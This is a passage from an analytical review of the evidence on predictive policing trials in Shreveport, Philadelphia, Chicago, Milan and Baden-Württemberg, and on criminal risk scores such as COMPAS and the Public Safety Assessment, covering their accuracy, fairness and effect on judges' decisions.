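Patrol hours fell sharply in September, as officers went on leave, fell ill or chose more attractive overtime. Yet both commands had their best crime results that month, and Command 2 had its worst in July, when it patrolled the most. Within Command 1, officers in the district with the larger fall in crime filled in only 31 interview cards in the first four months, compared with 413 in the other district. RAND suggests that the effect of earlier patrols may have lingered, that more detailed daily maps might have helped, or that the pattern may be chance. The reversal in November and December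 may have happened because the control districts greatly increased their overtime operations to prevent thefts of holiday presents.

The 35 percent fall remained statistically significant after a correction for the 18 tests RAND ran, so it deserves some weight. But RAND also found that crime in the two sets of districts had diverged by as much several times in the five years before the experiment. If the fall was real, it would be better evidence about Command 1's tactics than about the forecasts, since Command 2 had the same kind of map.

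RAND's remaining explanation is that the theory was wrong and the forecasts added too little to what officers already knew. The predicted squares hardly changed from month to month. During ride-alongs with RAND's researchers, officers looked at a newly printed map and said they already knew where the hot spots were. Those officers valued the program because it gave them time to talk to residents, which they could have done with any map. The trial was too small to show which of the three explanations was right, and more than one could be true.

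RAND estimated that the forecast districts cost 6 to 10 percent less to police. Much of that saving probably came from unfilled shifts. Officers worked 5,233 overtime hours in the forecast districts and 5,999 in the others, and no one told RAND that the hours had fallen because the program was succeeding.

### Philadelphia: what should officers do with a forecast?

*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) took the software's forecasts as given and tested different ways of policing the areas they flagged. The forecasts came from HunchLab, a commercial product that Azavea, a local company, later sold to ShotSpotter. The US Justice Department's research arm paid for the study. None of the researchers had a financial interest in either company, although a deputy police commissioner and a police analyst were among the authors.

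Twenty police districts took part, and chance divided them into four groups of five:

- In the "awareness" districts, officers heard about the forecast areas at roll call and visited them when they could.
- In the marked-car districts, officers got the same briefing, and a marked police car also spent the shift on the forecast areas.
- In the unmarked-car districts, the extra car was unmarked and its officers often wore plain clothes.
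- In the control districts, officers had no access to the software and worked as usual.

The first phase covered property crime on day shifts in the summer of 2015. The second covered violent crime on evening shifts the following winter, after the researchers randomly reassigned the districts. For each shift, the software picked three squares in every district, each 500 feet on a side. Officers patrolling a single city block had to drive through the streets around it, so the researchers also counted crimes in the adjoining squares.

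Property crime was 31 percent lower with marked cars than in the control districts, but the 95 percent range runs from 73 percent lower to 78 percent higher. The paper reports a two-tailed p-value of 0.208, but its published estimate and standard deviation imply about 0.4, so the printed figure looks one-tailed and the evidence is weaker than it appears. Compared with the control districts, property crime was 11 percent higher with briefings alone and 13 percent higher with unmarked cars. Violent crime was higher in all three groups, by 4 to 56 percent. None of these differences is distinguishable from chance.

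The percentages are large because the counts are small. The five control districts together recorded 68 property crimes in and around the forecast squares in three months, and 24 violent crimes in the second phase. A 31 percent fall would mean about 20 fewer property crimes across five districts over a summer, or about one fewer for every 22 eight-hour car shifts. The patrols would have prevented more crime if they also had a deterrent effect later in the day. Ratcliffe and colleagues found about 40 percent less property crime in the eight hours after the marked cars left, though that result was not significant either. They caution that the reductions were probably too small to affect crime across a district or the city.

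Even if the 31 percent reduction had been conclusive, it would not have shown that the forecasts were useful. The marked cars added visible patrol that the control districts did not get, and no district sent a dedicated car to areas chosen by an analyst or to the blocks with the most crime the year before. Earlier research suggests that such a car would have helped too. Ratcliffe and colleagues cite a review in which 80 percent of police programs aimed at hot spots reported noteworthy reductions in crime and disorder.

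The control districts provide a rough check on the forecasts' accuracy, since nobody there acted on them. On about 40 percent of days, a district had no property crime during the shift, so there was nothing to predict. The forecast squares and their neighbors covered 6.8 percent of the land and contained 13.9 percent of the property crimes, about twice what random placement would give. For the forecast squares without their neighbors, the predictive accuracy index averaged between 8 and 25 depending on the district, a range from which a vendor could pick a very flattering figure. The index also varied so much from day to day that the standard deviations were larger than the averages.

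HunchLab might have done better without the trial's constraints. The software had to pick exactly three squares in every district, however quiet or busy. The researchers also accepted a small random element in the choice of squares because officers in another city had complained that going back to the same place was boring, even though the most accurate forecast will often be the same as the previous day's.

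### Chicago: a list without a plan

Police in Shreveport and Philadelphia assigned patrols to the predicted squares. Chicago's police instead made a list of people at risk of gun violence, and largely left open what officers should do about it. The first version of this Strategic Subjects List, from March 2013, used only two facts about each person, both from arrest records: how many people arrested with him had later been killed, and how many homicide victims had been arrested not with him but with someone who had been arrested with him.

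In *Predictions put into practice* (2016), Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, who had also written RAND's Shreveport report, followed the 426 people on that list for a year. District commanders received the names and a general suggestion to use existing anti-gang programs, but no specific instructions. Most districts only told officers to visit the people on the list or to talk to them if they saw them. Only one of the 22 districts made a formal offer, in which the commander and a nonprofit representative went to people's homes, warned them of the danger they were in and could connect them with services. More than two-thirds of the 48 presentations the researchers watched at the department's performance meetings did not mention the list.

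Chicago would not assign people to the list at random, so the researchers needed another comparison. Police staff had edited the list of 426 people, and districts with few high-risk residents had filled their quotas with people who scored lower, so many people with high scores were left off. The researchers built a weighted comparison group from 17,754 people with at least one link to a homicide victim. The group resembled the listed people in age, race, arrest history and contact with police. The listed people still had higher risk scores, an average of 269 against 209, and the researchers adjusted for that difference statistically. The Evidence-Based Policing Matrix, a database of police research, classes the study as rigorous and its result as "no evidence of effect", according to CEBCP's *Individuals*.

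People on the list were not measurably safer than the comparison group. Their odds of being shot were about 20 percent lower, but the margin of error runs from 63 percent lower to 75 percent higher, so a useful benefit and a serious harm are both possible. Three of the 426 were killed that year, a homicide rate of 0.7 percent, which is more than 200 times that of residents with no criminal record. But Chicago had 405 homicides in the same period, so even a program that protected everyone on the list perfectly would have prevented fewer than 1 percent of them.

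The one statistically significant difference was that people on the list were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, although that is based on nine arrests among the 426 and five in the matched group. Chicago police told Saunders and colleagues that after a shooting, officers looked through the list for suspects. If so, police had turned a list meant to identify potential victims as well as offenders into an investigative tool. The researchers thought it unlikely that the attention had provoked more violence, but they could not rule it out because the records lacked a shooting date for four of the nine arrests.

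The study also shows how easily a before-and-after figure can mislead. Using a statistical model of monthly homicides, the researchers found a significant drop of 3.9 per month after the list appeared. But homicides were already falling before the list existed. When the researchers ran the same model with false, earlier starting dates, they found larger drops of 4.2 homicides a month from October 2012 and 6.3 from February 2013.

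The developers at the Illinois Institute of Technology kept improving the model. By their own account, 29 percent of the 400 people a later version ranked highest were involved in gun violence within 18 months. If that figure is right, the later version forecast much better than the first. But the first version's problem was at least as much that nobody had decided what its forecasts were for.

### Milan: forecasts that led to arrests

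The strongest evidence for forecasting comes from Milan, where police have used software called KeyCrime against robberies of shops, banks and other businesses since 2008. A team of four officers telephones victims the day after a robbery, collects camera footage, and uses the software to link robberies that seem to involve the same person or vehicle. Patrols then receive a report on each active group rather than a general map of risk. The report includes photographs, the kind of business the group tends to rob, and the likely neighborhood and time of its next robbery. Plainclothes officers sometimes wait outside the likely targets.

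*Crime is Terribly Revealing* (Mastrobuoni, 2019) compares the two police forces that patrol Milan, the Polizia, which had KeyCrime, and the Carabinieri, which did not. The city has three sectors, and the forces swap sectors roughly every six hours, with the Polizia always covering two. Which force handles a robbery therefore depends mostly on where and when it happens. This makes the assignment close to random for each of more than 2,000 robberies, whereas Shreveport had only six districts to assign at random.

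To allow for possible differences in skill unrelated to the software, Mastrobuoni compared the two forces on the first robbery by each group of robbers, when KeyCrime had no earlier robberies to work from. The forces did equally well. On later robberies by the same group, the Polizia were 8 percentage points more likely to make an arrest before the group struck again, a large gain given an overall rate of 14 percent. A second test used the one-day delay before the team entered new information. The Polizia's advantage appeared only after the update, and the Carabinieri's results showed no similar jump.

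This is good evidence that something about the Polizia's system led to more arrests, but it is less clear that the algorithm did. Officers had to compare photographs on a screen because the software couldn't match them, and the Carabinieri had no equivalent team interviewing victims and writing reports. A city that bought the program without the four officers might see a much smaller increase in arrests.

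The data also have weaknesses. The Polizia's own team decided which robberies to link, and if it linked more of them in cases its colleagues had solved, that could explain part of the measured advantage. Mastrobuoni reports that the team made links whether or not there had been an arrest. The team may also have missed some Carabinieri cases in the first year, when the Carabinieri were recorded as having 26 percent of first robberies and 19 percent of later ones, instead of the expected third or so of each. Mastrobuoni found similar effects in later years, when the shares were closer to a third.

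The effect on crime is more doubtful. Bank robberies in Milan had been rising and began to fall around the time the software arrived, from about 1.4 a month per 100,000 residents to about 0.5 over the next few years. Mastrobuoni acknowledges that a fall like this is weak evidence on its own. He tried to build a synthetic control from other large Italian cities, but none had a trend like Milan's, so he used a more flexible method that let Milan's earlier trend continue. He estimated a reduction of almost 1.5 robberies a month per 100,000 residents. The actual fall was only 0.9, so much of the estimated benefit depends on the assumption that robberies would have kept rising for years. Other kinds of crime did not fall at the same time, which makes a general improvement in the city a less likely explanation.

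KeyCrime's founder, a Milan police officer named Mario Venturi, calls the study the first independent evaluation of any predictive policing software. According to the University of Essex's entry in REF 2021, a national assessment of British research, Venturi had approached Mastrobuoni to do the research, which then guided the product's development and helped Venturi leave the police to run the company. Mastrobuoni writes that he received the data before he decided to evaluate the software. The university has its own reason to advertise the result, and its *Imagine being able to predict a crime in the future* puts the savings at close to €2.5 million in one year. None of this undermines the rotation of the two forces, which neither Venturi nor Mastrobuoni arranged, and the paper passed peer review at *The Review of Economic Studies*. But the study is only partly independent, because the records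 of individual robberies, on which the arrest result depends, came from the product's users. The monthly bank robbery figures came from the Italian Banking Association.

### Baden-Württemberg: one evaluation, two readings

Police in the German state of Baden-Württemberg tried PRECOBS, a commercial product for preventing burglary, in and around Stuttgart and Karlsruhe from October 2015 to April 2016. *Predictive Policing als Instrument zur Prävention von Wohnungseinbruchdiebstahl* (Gerstner and Dohse, 2022), a report on a second pilot, notes that burglaries in the state had risen steeply from 2007 to 2014. A long rise often ends for reasons unrelated to software, so a simple before-and-after comparison could be misleading.

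PRECOBS, like PredPol, builds on the finding that one burglary makes others nearby more likely for a while, but its method is simpler. It checks each new burglary for signs that have preceded further burglaries, such as the method of entry and the goods taken. If the signs match and the area has a history of repeat burglaries, the software proposes an alert for the surrounding 500 meters over seven days. A police operator then accepts or rejects it. In the pilot, operators accepted 183 of 206 proposed alerts.

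The police commissioned the Max Planck Institute in Freiburg to evaluate the pilot but gave its researchers no say in the design, so there was no control group. Location data from police cars confirmed that officers responded to the alerts, with 73 percent more police presence in the alert areas on average. That is much better evidence of effort than Los Angeles had. A further burglary occurred in about a quarter of the alert areas. Nobody knows how many there would have been without the patrols, so the figure doesn't show whether the forecasts were poor or the patrols deterred burglars.

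Burglary totals revealed little about whether the software worked. They fell in Stuttgart, but they had also fallen the winter before, and in the city of Karlsruhe they rose 58 percent. The change in where burglaries occurred was more promising. Burglaries in the areas the software covered had clustered in earlier winters, but the researchers found no significant clustering during the pilot, which is the result successful patrols should produce. However, a pattern can lose significance simply because there are fewer burglaries to analyze, and one winter is a short test. In Stuttgart, alerts with more recorded police activity had fewer follow-up burglaries, though the researchers found no such relationship in the car data there.

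Police in the pilot also disagreed about whether to keep the software. In a survey of 730 officers, 62 percent of those who answered in Karlsruhe wanted to keep it, compared with 41 percent in Stuttgart. Support was lowest among officers who dealt with the most alerts. Officers in Stuttgart often had to neglect other work while an alert was active.

In *Predictive Policing*, Gerstner (2019) sums up the evaluation by calling the forecasts possible "to a certain extent" and their preventive effects moderate. The state's data protection commissioner, in the press release *Big Data bei der Polizei* (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, 2017), read the same evaluation as showing hardly any positive effects. Both readings are a little too confident, because the study had no control group and so could not establish whether the effect was moderate or close to zero.

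### Why Milan looks different

The effect found in Milan was on arrests. None of the five evaluations shows convincingly that forecasts reduced crime, which is harder both to achieve and to detect. Part of the difference between the Milan and American results is therefore statistical. Mastrobuoni could compare thousands of robberies, while the American trials tested for modest changes in small numbers of crimes and could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit.

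The results also depend on what the forecasts were compared with. The encouraging signs in Philadelphia and Baden-Württemberg come from places where police added patrols to the forecast areas, so they may be due to the patrols. Shreveport is the only one of the five where both sides had extra patrols and differed mainly in the map, and there the forecasts had no detectable advantage. PredPol's trial also compared two maps, and its daily crime counts show no clear difference. Two small trials can't prove that the choice of map is unimportant, but they give a police force little reason to pay much for a better one.

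KeyCrime's reports also contained details a patrol officer was unlikely to know, such as what a robber looked like, what he drove and which shops he preferred. Shreveport's officers mostly got a map of places they could have named themselves. Chicago's list named individuals, but the event it forecast was rare, and fewer than one listed person in a hundred was killed in a year. Among Milan robbers whom police linked to a further robbery, 60 percent struck again within a week, so officers who watched the right kind of shop for a few days had a real chance of seeing something, and they knew what to do if they did.

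## How accurate are criminal risk scores outside their makers' own studies?

Court risk scores predict whether police will arrest a defendant again. This happens to a large share of defendants within two years, so it is much more common than the event Chicago's list predicted. Most research on these scores concerns COMPAS, which Northpointe (now Equivant) developed in 1998. Agencies had used it to score more than a million people by 2018, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). In 2013, police found Eric Loomis driving a car that had been used in a shooting. The judge considered his COMPAS score as well as his criminal record when sentencing him, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018).

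### From questionnaire to score

COMPAS starts with a questionnaire of up to 137 items, which staff complete from official records and an interview. Most of the answers describe a person's needs, such as drug treatment, and play no part in the forecasts. The company's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) sets out the violence score as a weighted sum of five inputs:

violence score = w₁ × history of violence + w₂ × history of noncompliance + w₃ × work and education problems − w₄ × current age − w₅ × age at first arrest

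Noncompliance includes breaking the terms of earlier supervision. The company keeps the weights (w₁ to w₅) secret. A separate score for general reoffending relies mainly on criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of delinquency.

Age strongly affects the score. In the guide's hypothetical example, a 51-year-old man with five arrests for violence or weapons, the first at 33, scores only 3 out of 10 for violence. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, he would score 8.

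The software scores people from 1 to 10 by comparing each person's raw total with those of a "norm group" of other offenders and reporting which tenth of the group it falls in. A 4 means that about 30 percent of the group scored lower and 60 percent scored higher. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The norm data came from assessments in 2004 and 2005, and each agency chooses which group to use. An 8 therefore doesn't mean a fixed chance of reoffending, and the same person could score differently at an agency that chose another group.

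### What an AUC of 0.7 means

In the guide, Northpointe listed seven studies of the two scores, most of them its own, with AUCs from 0.65 to 0.74. It described 0.70 to 0.75 as "moderate to strong" accuracy and concluded that COMPAS generally matched or beat rival questionnaires such as the LSI-R. The developers also judged most of the scales acceptable in a peer-reviewed validation study, *Evaluating the Predictive Validity of the Compas Risk and Needs Assessment System* (Brennan, Dieterich and Ehret, 2009).

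With an AUC of 0.70, a person who goes on to reoffend scores higher than one who doesn't about seven times in ten, compared with five in ten by chance. Suppose police will arrest 40 of 100 defendants again, the scores of those 40 and of the other 60 follow bell curves of the same width, and a court sets its cutoff for high risk midway between the two peaks. The court will label 47 people high risk, and police will arrest 26 of them again. It will label the other 53 low risk, and police will arrest 14 of them again. The court is right about 65 of the 100 people, compared with 60 if it had assumed that nobody would reoffend.

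### Did outsiders get the same figure?

Criminal risk scores mostly held up outside their makers' own studies, although the first independent tests were weak. Fass, Heilbrun and colleagues (2008), in *The LSI-R and the COMPAS*, studied 975 men and concluded, according to Northpointe's guide, that accuracy varied widely by ethnicity. Northpointe objected that only 276 of the men had outcome data and that only one white man among them had reoffended. If those counts are right, the objection is sound, because one reoffender is too few to measure accuracy for white men.

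In 2007, Jennifer Skeem and Jennifer Eno Louden assessed the evidence on COMPAS for California's prison system. David Farabee and three colleagues then tested the scores on 25,009 people leaving the state's prisons. They found an AUC of 0.70 for any arrest and 0.65 for violent offenses, and Northpointe included both figures in its own table. The California State Auditor concluded in *Report 2010-124* (2011) that the benefits of COMPAS had "yet to be realized" and that the corrections department could not show what it had spent.

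New York's state justice agency tested the general score on people on probation and reported an AUC of 0.71 (Lansing, 2012, *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Need Assessment Study*). Police rearrested 16.9 percent of people with low scores, 32.7 percent with medium scores and 53.8 percent with high scores.

The sheriff of Broward County, Florida, commissioned Florida State University to test COMPAS locally. Blomberg, Bales and colleagues (2010), in *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument*, matched scores to jail records for 5,575 people released before trial in 2009. In Broward, COMPAS gives each defendant separate scores for any new offense, violence and missed court dates. The table shows how often each event happened within six months.

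| Score on that scale | New arrest for any offense | New arrest for violence | Missed court date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3% | 1.5% | 7.2% |
| 4 | 17.9% | 1.9% | 10.9% |
| 7 | 27.1% | 4.0% | 18.1% |
| 10 | 48.9% | 7.1% | 12.4% |

*The violence figure for a score of 10 rests on fewer than ten cases.*

Broward County began using COMPAS for pretrial decisions in May 2008, and Blomberg and colleagues found no earlier study that had validated it for that purpose. In their own study, the general score distinguished higher-risk from lower-risk people well, but the score for missing court did not. People with a 10 missed court less often than people with a 7, and over all the follow-up periods, 23 of 50 comparisons between neighboring scores failed to show the expected increase in missed court dates. The researchers still concluded that this score was valid. That conclusion is generous, because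 a bail judge needs to know whether the defendant will come back to court.

### ProPublica and the Broward data

ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward in 2013 and 2014 and checked for new charges over the next two years. Its 2016 investigation, *Machine Bias*, counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. Of the people COMPAS marked as likely to reoffend, 61 percent did. For violent crime the figure was 20 percent, and ProPublica called the violence score "remarkably unreliable".

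The 20 percent is higher than the base rate. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) reports that police rearrested 11 percent of people for a violent crime in a sample of 1,000 cases from the same data. People with higher violence scores were perhaps twice as likely as the average defendant to be violent, though four in five of them had no violent charge. A judge could reasonably use such a score to decide who should check in with an officer more often, but it is a poor reason to jail someone. Overall accuracy, which was 89 percent in Lin and colleagues' sample, doesn't show any of this, because predicting that nobody will be violent is also right 89 percent of the time.

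Other researchers reused ProPublica's data heavily and found faults in it. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, showed that ProPublica had required a full two years of follow-up for people without new arrests but not for people with them. The two-year file therefore contains too many reoffenders, which inflates the rearrest rate and precision figures like the 61 percent. The mistake has much less effect on the AUC or on error rates within each group, because those don't depend on how many reoffenders the file contains. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) also reports that some people had no charge near the date of their COMPAS screening, which suggests that some court records are missing.

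*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.68 for the risk scores of about 11,000 Broward defendants, which is in line with studies from other places.

### Why both sides of the fairness dispute had a point

ProPublica's famous finding was that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a medium or high score. Among defendants who did reoffend, white defendants were almost twice as likely as Black ones to have a low score. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder from outside the company, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp rejected the charge of bias. Researchers in this field usually test for bias by checking whether a given score means the same chance of reoffending in each group. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2016) noted that early studies using that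 standard had found evidence of bias by gender but not by race.

The two tests of fairness conflict whenever one group has more rearrests than the other and the forecasts are imperfect. For example, a score could mean the same thing in two groups of 100 people, where 60 percent of "high risk" people and 20 percent of "low risk" people in each group reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
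| People who reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| High risk: reoffend / don't | 45 / 30 | 15 / 10 |
| Low risk: reoffend / don't | 5 / 20 | 15 / 60 |
| Non-reoffenders labeled high risk | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Reoffenders labeled low risk | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

The same thing follows from the formula for precision given for the gunshot detector. With base rate *b*, detection rate *d*, false alarm rate *f* and precision *v*, it rearranges to

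*f* = *d* × *b* ÷ (1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*) ÷ *v*.

If a risk score has the same precision and detection rate for two groups that reoffend at different rates, its false alarm rates for those groups must differ. The only exception for a useful score is perfect precision, which makes the false alarm rate zero for both groups.

Age explains some of the gap in Broward. Black defendants were younger on average when staff scored them, and younger people are charged with new crimes more often. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) argues that a model using age alone would look about as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. The unequal error rates are therefore not good evidence that the formula treats race as a risk factor. They still reflect a real burden on people who scored high and did not reoffend, and statistics cannot settle how much weight a court should give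 that burden.

### Untrained people and a two-variable formula

In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) tested whether courts needed COMPAS to predict reoffending as accurately as it did. They recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of Broward County defendants, listing sex, age, current charge and numbers of adult and juvenile offenses. Participants guessed whether each defendant would reoffend within two years and then learned whether they were right. On average, their guesses were 62 percent accurate, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also found that a simple formula using only age and number of prior convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

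Equivant replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk score has six inputs, not the 137 that Dressel and Farid had attributed to it. That is fair, although some of the inputs are composites, and the general score draws on 25 questionnaire items, according to the company's guide. The correction also helps the critics, because a formula with six inputs is less likely than one with 137 to capture something that age and prior convictions miss.

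Equivant also suspected that Dressel and Farid had fitted and tested their formula on the same people, which makes any formula look more accurate than it is. With two variables and thousands of defendants, that effect would be tiny. A better objection is that the simple formula had an advantage because Dressel and Farid fitted it to Broward data, while Northpointe had built COMPAS on data from elsewhere. But a county with its own records could have the same advantage. Finally, Equivant argued that the study confirmed COMPAS's "good predictability", with an AUC around the accepted 0.70. The study does support that, but it leaves open why a court should pay for COMPAS when a formula using two facts already in the file predicts just as well.

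The comparison with untrained people has held up less well. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, with 64 percent accuracy for people and 65 percent for COMPAS. But when participants judged the risk of violent rearrest without feedback, their accuracy fell to 60 percent, against 89 percent for COMPAS, because they greatly overestimated how many defendants would be violent. In another test, participants read fuller descriptions of people scored with the LSI-R. The half they ranked as riskiest included 58 percent of those who later returned to prison, barely better than chance, while the LSI-R's riskiest half included 74 percent.

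These later conditions are closer to a courtroom, because judges read long files and rarely learn how their forecasts turned out. Dressel and Farid's experiment is therefore weak evidence that judges forecast as well as COMPAS does. Forecasting is also only part of what judges do with a score.

Lin and colleagues also tested their own regressions, which are standard statistical formulas, and these predicted better than COMPAS and the LSI-R. On the original Broward task, a regression using the five facts shown to participants was right 68 percent of the time, slightly more often than COMPAS. In the prison test, a regression using the fuller information ranked 80 percent of the people who returned to prison in the top half for risk, compared with 74 percent for the LSI-R.

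### What rearrest leaves out

All of these studies measure arrests, charges, convictions or returns to prison, not crime itself. They count someone who commits a burglary without being caught as a success, and can count someone whom police arrest by mistake as a failure. Like forecasts of where crime will happen, a risk score can also do well partly by predicting police activity, and a validation study that uses arrests as its outcome cannot detect this.

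Scores can also change the outcome they predict. In Broward, pretrial staff recommended electronic monitoring for people with combined scores of 8 to 10. Monitoring might deter them from crime or make their offenses easier to detect. Barenstein cites Bo Cowgill's finding that longer time on bail also affects reoffending.

### Why a score can fail in a new place

A score can rank people correctly and still mislead about how risky they are. If rearrests fell by half at every score, people with an 8 would still be riskier than people with a 4, but an 8 would mean half the risk it used to. The ranking can also get worse when a county uses the score for different people or a different decision. The New York City study *COMPAS Validation Study* (2016) began because the city's mental health courts were already using COMPAS to assess people with serious mental illness, and nobody knew whether it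 worked for them. By 2019, the company behind COMPAS was validating a California-specific pretrial score to replace its general one there, according to Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019).

Recent local evidence is scarce, and much new research still reuses the Broward scores from 2013 and 2014. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026), for example, uses them to test whether COMPAS measures any risk beyond being under 25. A newer local test comes from the jail in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, which uses COMPAS to assign inmates to minimum, medium or maximum security. In a draft report prepared for the jail, *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, Severson (2026) examined 40,170 stays between 2021 and 2024. The study measured whether inmates broke jail rules, so it provides little evidence about rearrest.

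The AUC was 0.585, much closer to guessing than the figures from courts and probation. Severson notes that three security levels are a coarse measure, which probably understates how well the full score ranks people. He supports keeping COMPAS as one part of the jail's system because inmates broke the rules more often at higher security levels, in 9.9 percent of minimum-security stays, 16.6 percent of medium-security stays and 26.6 percent of maximum-security stays.

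Much of that difference reflects length of stay. Maximum-security stays averaged 63 days and minimum-security stays 22, so inmates at the higher level had far more time to get into trouble. Severson counted 235 incidents per 1,000 inmates over 30 days at minimum security, 240 at medium and 276 at maximum. Incident rates differed much more by age than by security level. Within minimum security, inmates aged 17 to 24 had nearly three times the expected rate of those over 39. Conditions at each level may also affect how inmates behave or how often staff report incidents, so even the adjusted figures are an imperfect test of the forecast.

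### How wide was the gap?

The company's accuracy figures for predicting rearrest were close to those of outsiders. The larger problem was that the comparisons Northpointe relied on didn't test whether a long questionnaire predicts better than a short formula. Northpointe compared COMPAS with rival questionnaires and cited research showing that statistical tools beat human judgment. When researchers compared COMPAS with a short formula in Broward, COMPAS predicted no better. The choice also affects staff time. Broward's pretrial staff completed 9,408 assessments in 2009 at about 20 minutes each, or some 3,100 hours. A formula based on age and prior convictions would still have required someone to check the records, but not the jail interviews that Broward's staff conducted at 2:30 every morning.

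## Did courts decide better with risk scores?

A risk score helps a court only if it changes judges' decisions for the better. Validation studies like the ones on COMPAS test the forecasts but not the decisions. Researchers have studied judges' decisions in several states, including in two randomized trials, in Wisconsin and Utah, of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the pretrial score that the Arnold foundation developed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider research and concluded that automated aids have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

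### From nine facts to a recommendation

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant on a promise to return or to demand cash bail, and whether to add conditions such as regular check-ins. To calculate the PSA, staff look up nine facts in official records: the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether other charges are pending, and six facts about past convictions, sentences and missed court dates. Race and sex play no part, and nobody has to interview the defendant. The formula gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a violent one. The developers used about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions and validated the formula on another 500,000, according to APPR's *PSA Research Summary* (2021). (APPR, or Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, is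 an initiative that helps courts use the tool.)

APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) tell courts to report the three results separately and to list all nine facts. Judges usually also get a recommendation from a table that each jurisdiction writes for itself. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, for example, sorts defendants into five risk levels. Someone with a 1 on both scales is in level 1, anyone with a 6 for missing court is in level 5, and a violence flag raises the level by one. Another county could give the same defendant different advice. A trial of the PSA therefore tests a national formula and a local policy together.

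### What the foundation reported

The foundation, now called Arnold Ventures, gives the PSA away, so it has no sales to protect, but it does have a reputation and a policy goal of reducing unnecessary detention before trial. According to a document published by Bleeding Heartland (2019), an Iowa political website, the foundation approached Harvard's Access to Justice Lab about a randomized evaluation in two Iowa counties, the kind of test that vendors tend to avoid.

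Arnold Ventures reported favorable results from early adopters. *Pretrial reform in Mecklenburg County leads to increased pretrial release* described a study of more than 60,000 people in the North Carolina county that includes Charlotte. After the county adopted the PSA in 2014, judges used money bail less and released more people on a promise to return, with no increase in missed court dates or new crime. The study, *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Redcross, Henderson and colleagues, 2019), came from MDRC, an outside research organization, and was much better evidence than a vendor's before-and-after figure. But it evaluated a package of policy changes. The county had also trained judges and magistrates in the standards for release and detention, which might have increased releases without any score.

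After courts adopted risk assessment, pretrial detention fell sharply in New Jersey but rose in Lucas County, Ohio, according to an opinion article in The Hill.

### Kentucky: a change that faded

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. A 2011 reform made the scores mandatory and recommended that judges not set money bail for lower-risk defendants. Law professor Megan Stevenson found in a 2018 study that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the reform. More than half of that increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, and Stevenson told The Intercept in 2020 that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

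Far fewer additional people left jail than the 13 points suggest. In a brief for the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) reported that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63 to 67 percent. The increase was smaller than 13 points probably because many defendants who no longer had to post bail would have paid it anyway. If judges had followed the tool every time, the release rate would have risen by 37 points. The reported increase is a before-and-after comparison, although other causes are less likely to explain a jump right after a new rule than a gradual drift.

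The economist Alex Albright used the same reform to ask why judges responded at all. The recommendation to avoid money bail applied only to defendants below a cutoff score, so Albright could compare cases on either side of it, before and after June 2011. Courts had already been using the scores, which means the recommendation added no new information about a defendant's risk. If judges used the tool only to make better predictions, their decisions should not have changed. Instead, the recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 50 percent. (That is a relative increase in the decisions judges made, so it is compatible with a small rise in the number of people leaving jail.)

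Albright's explanation is that judges face less blame for a crime committed by a defendant they released if the official advice was to release. The Associated Press (2019) attended a hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, that fits this account. The defendant had three pending misdemeanor cases, one of them over a fight with his fiancée, and had missed a court date. Court commissioner Brian Asmus called it "a close call" and released him, saying that he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment".

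If judges were jailing people mainly to protect themselves from blame, a lenient recommendation may be useful because it gives them cover. But that cover does not make their forecasts more accurate, and in Kentucky it did not help all defendants equally. Albright found that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score.

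### Virginia: judges with other aims

Virginia's courts used a different score to help sentence people convicted of felonies. In a non-randomized study, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges responded to the score by giving longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. They found no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. The state had explicitly told judges that the tool was supposed to reduce prison populations, according to the abstract of Stevenson's talk for the Harvard Data Science Initiative, *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021).

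Judges tended to override high risk scores for young defendants and treat them leniently, according to an earlier version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. Scores like these depend heavily on age, so judges who discount age lose much of the information in the score. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because a sentence is also a judgment about blame, and courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

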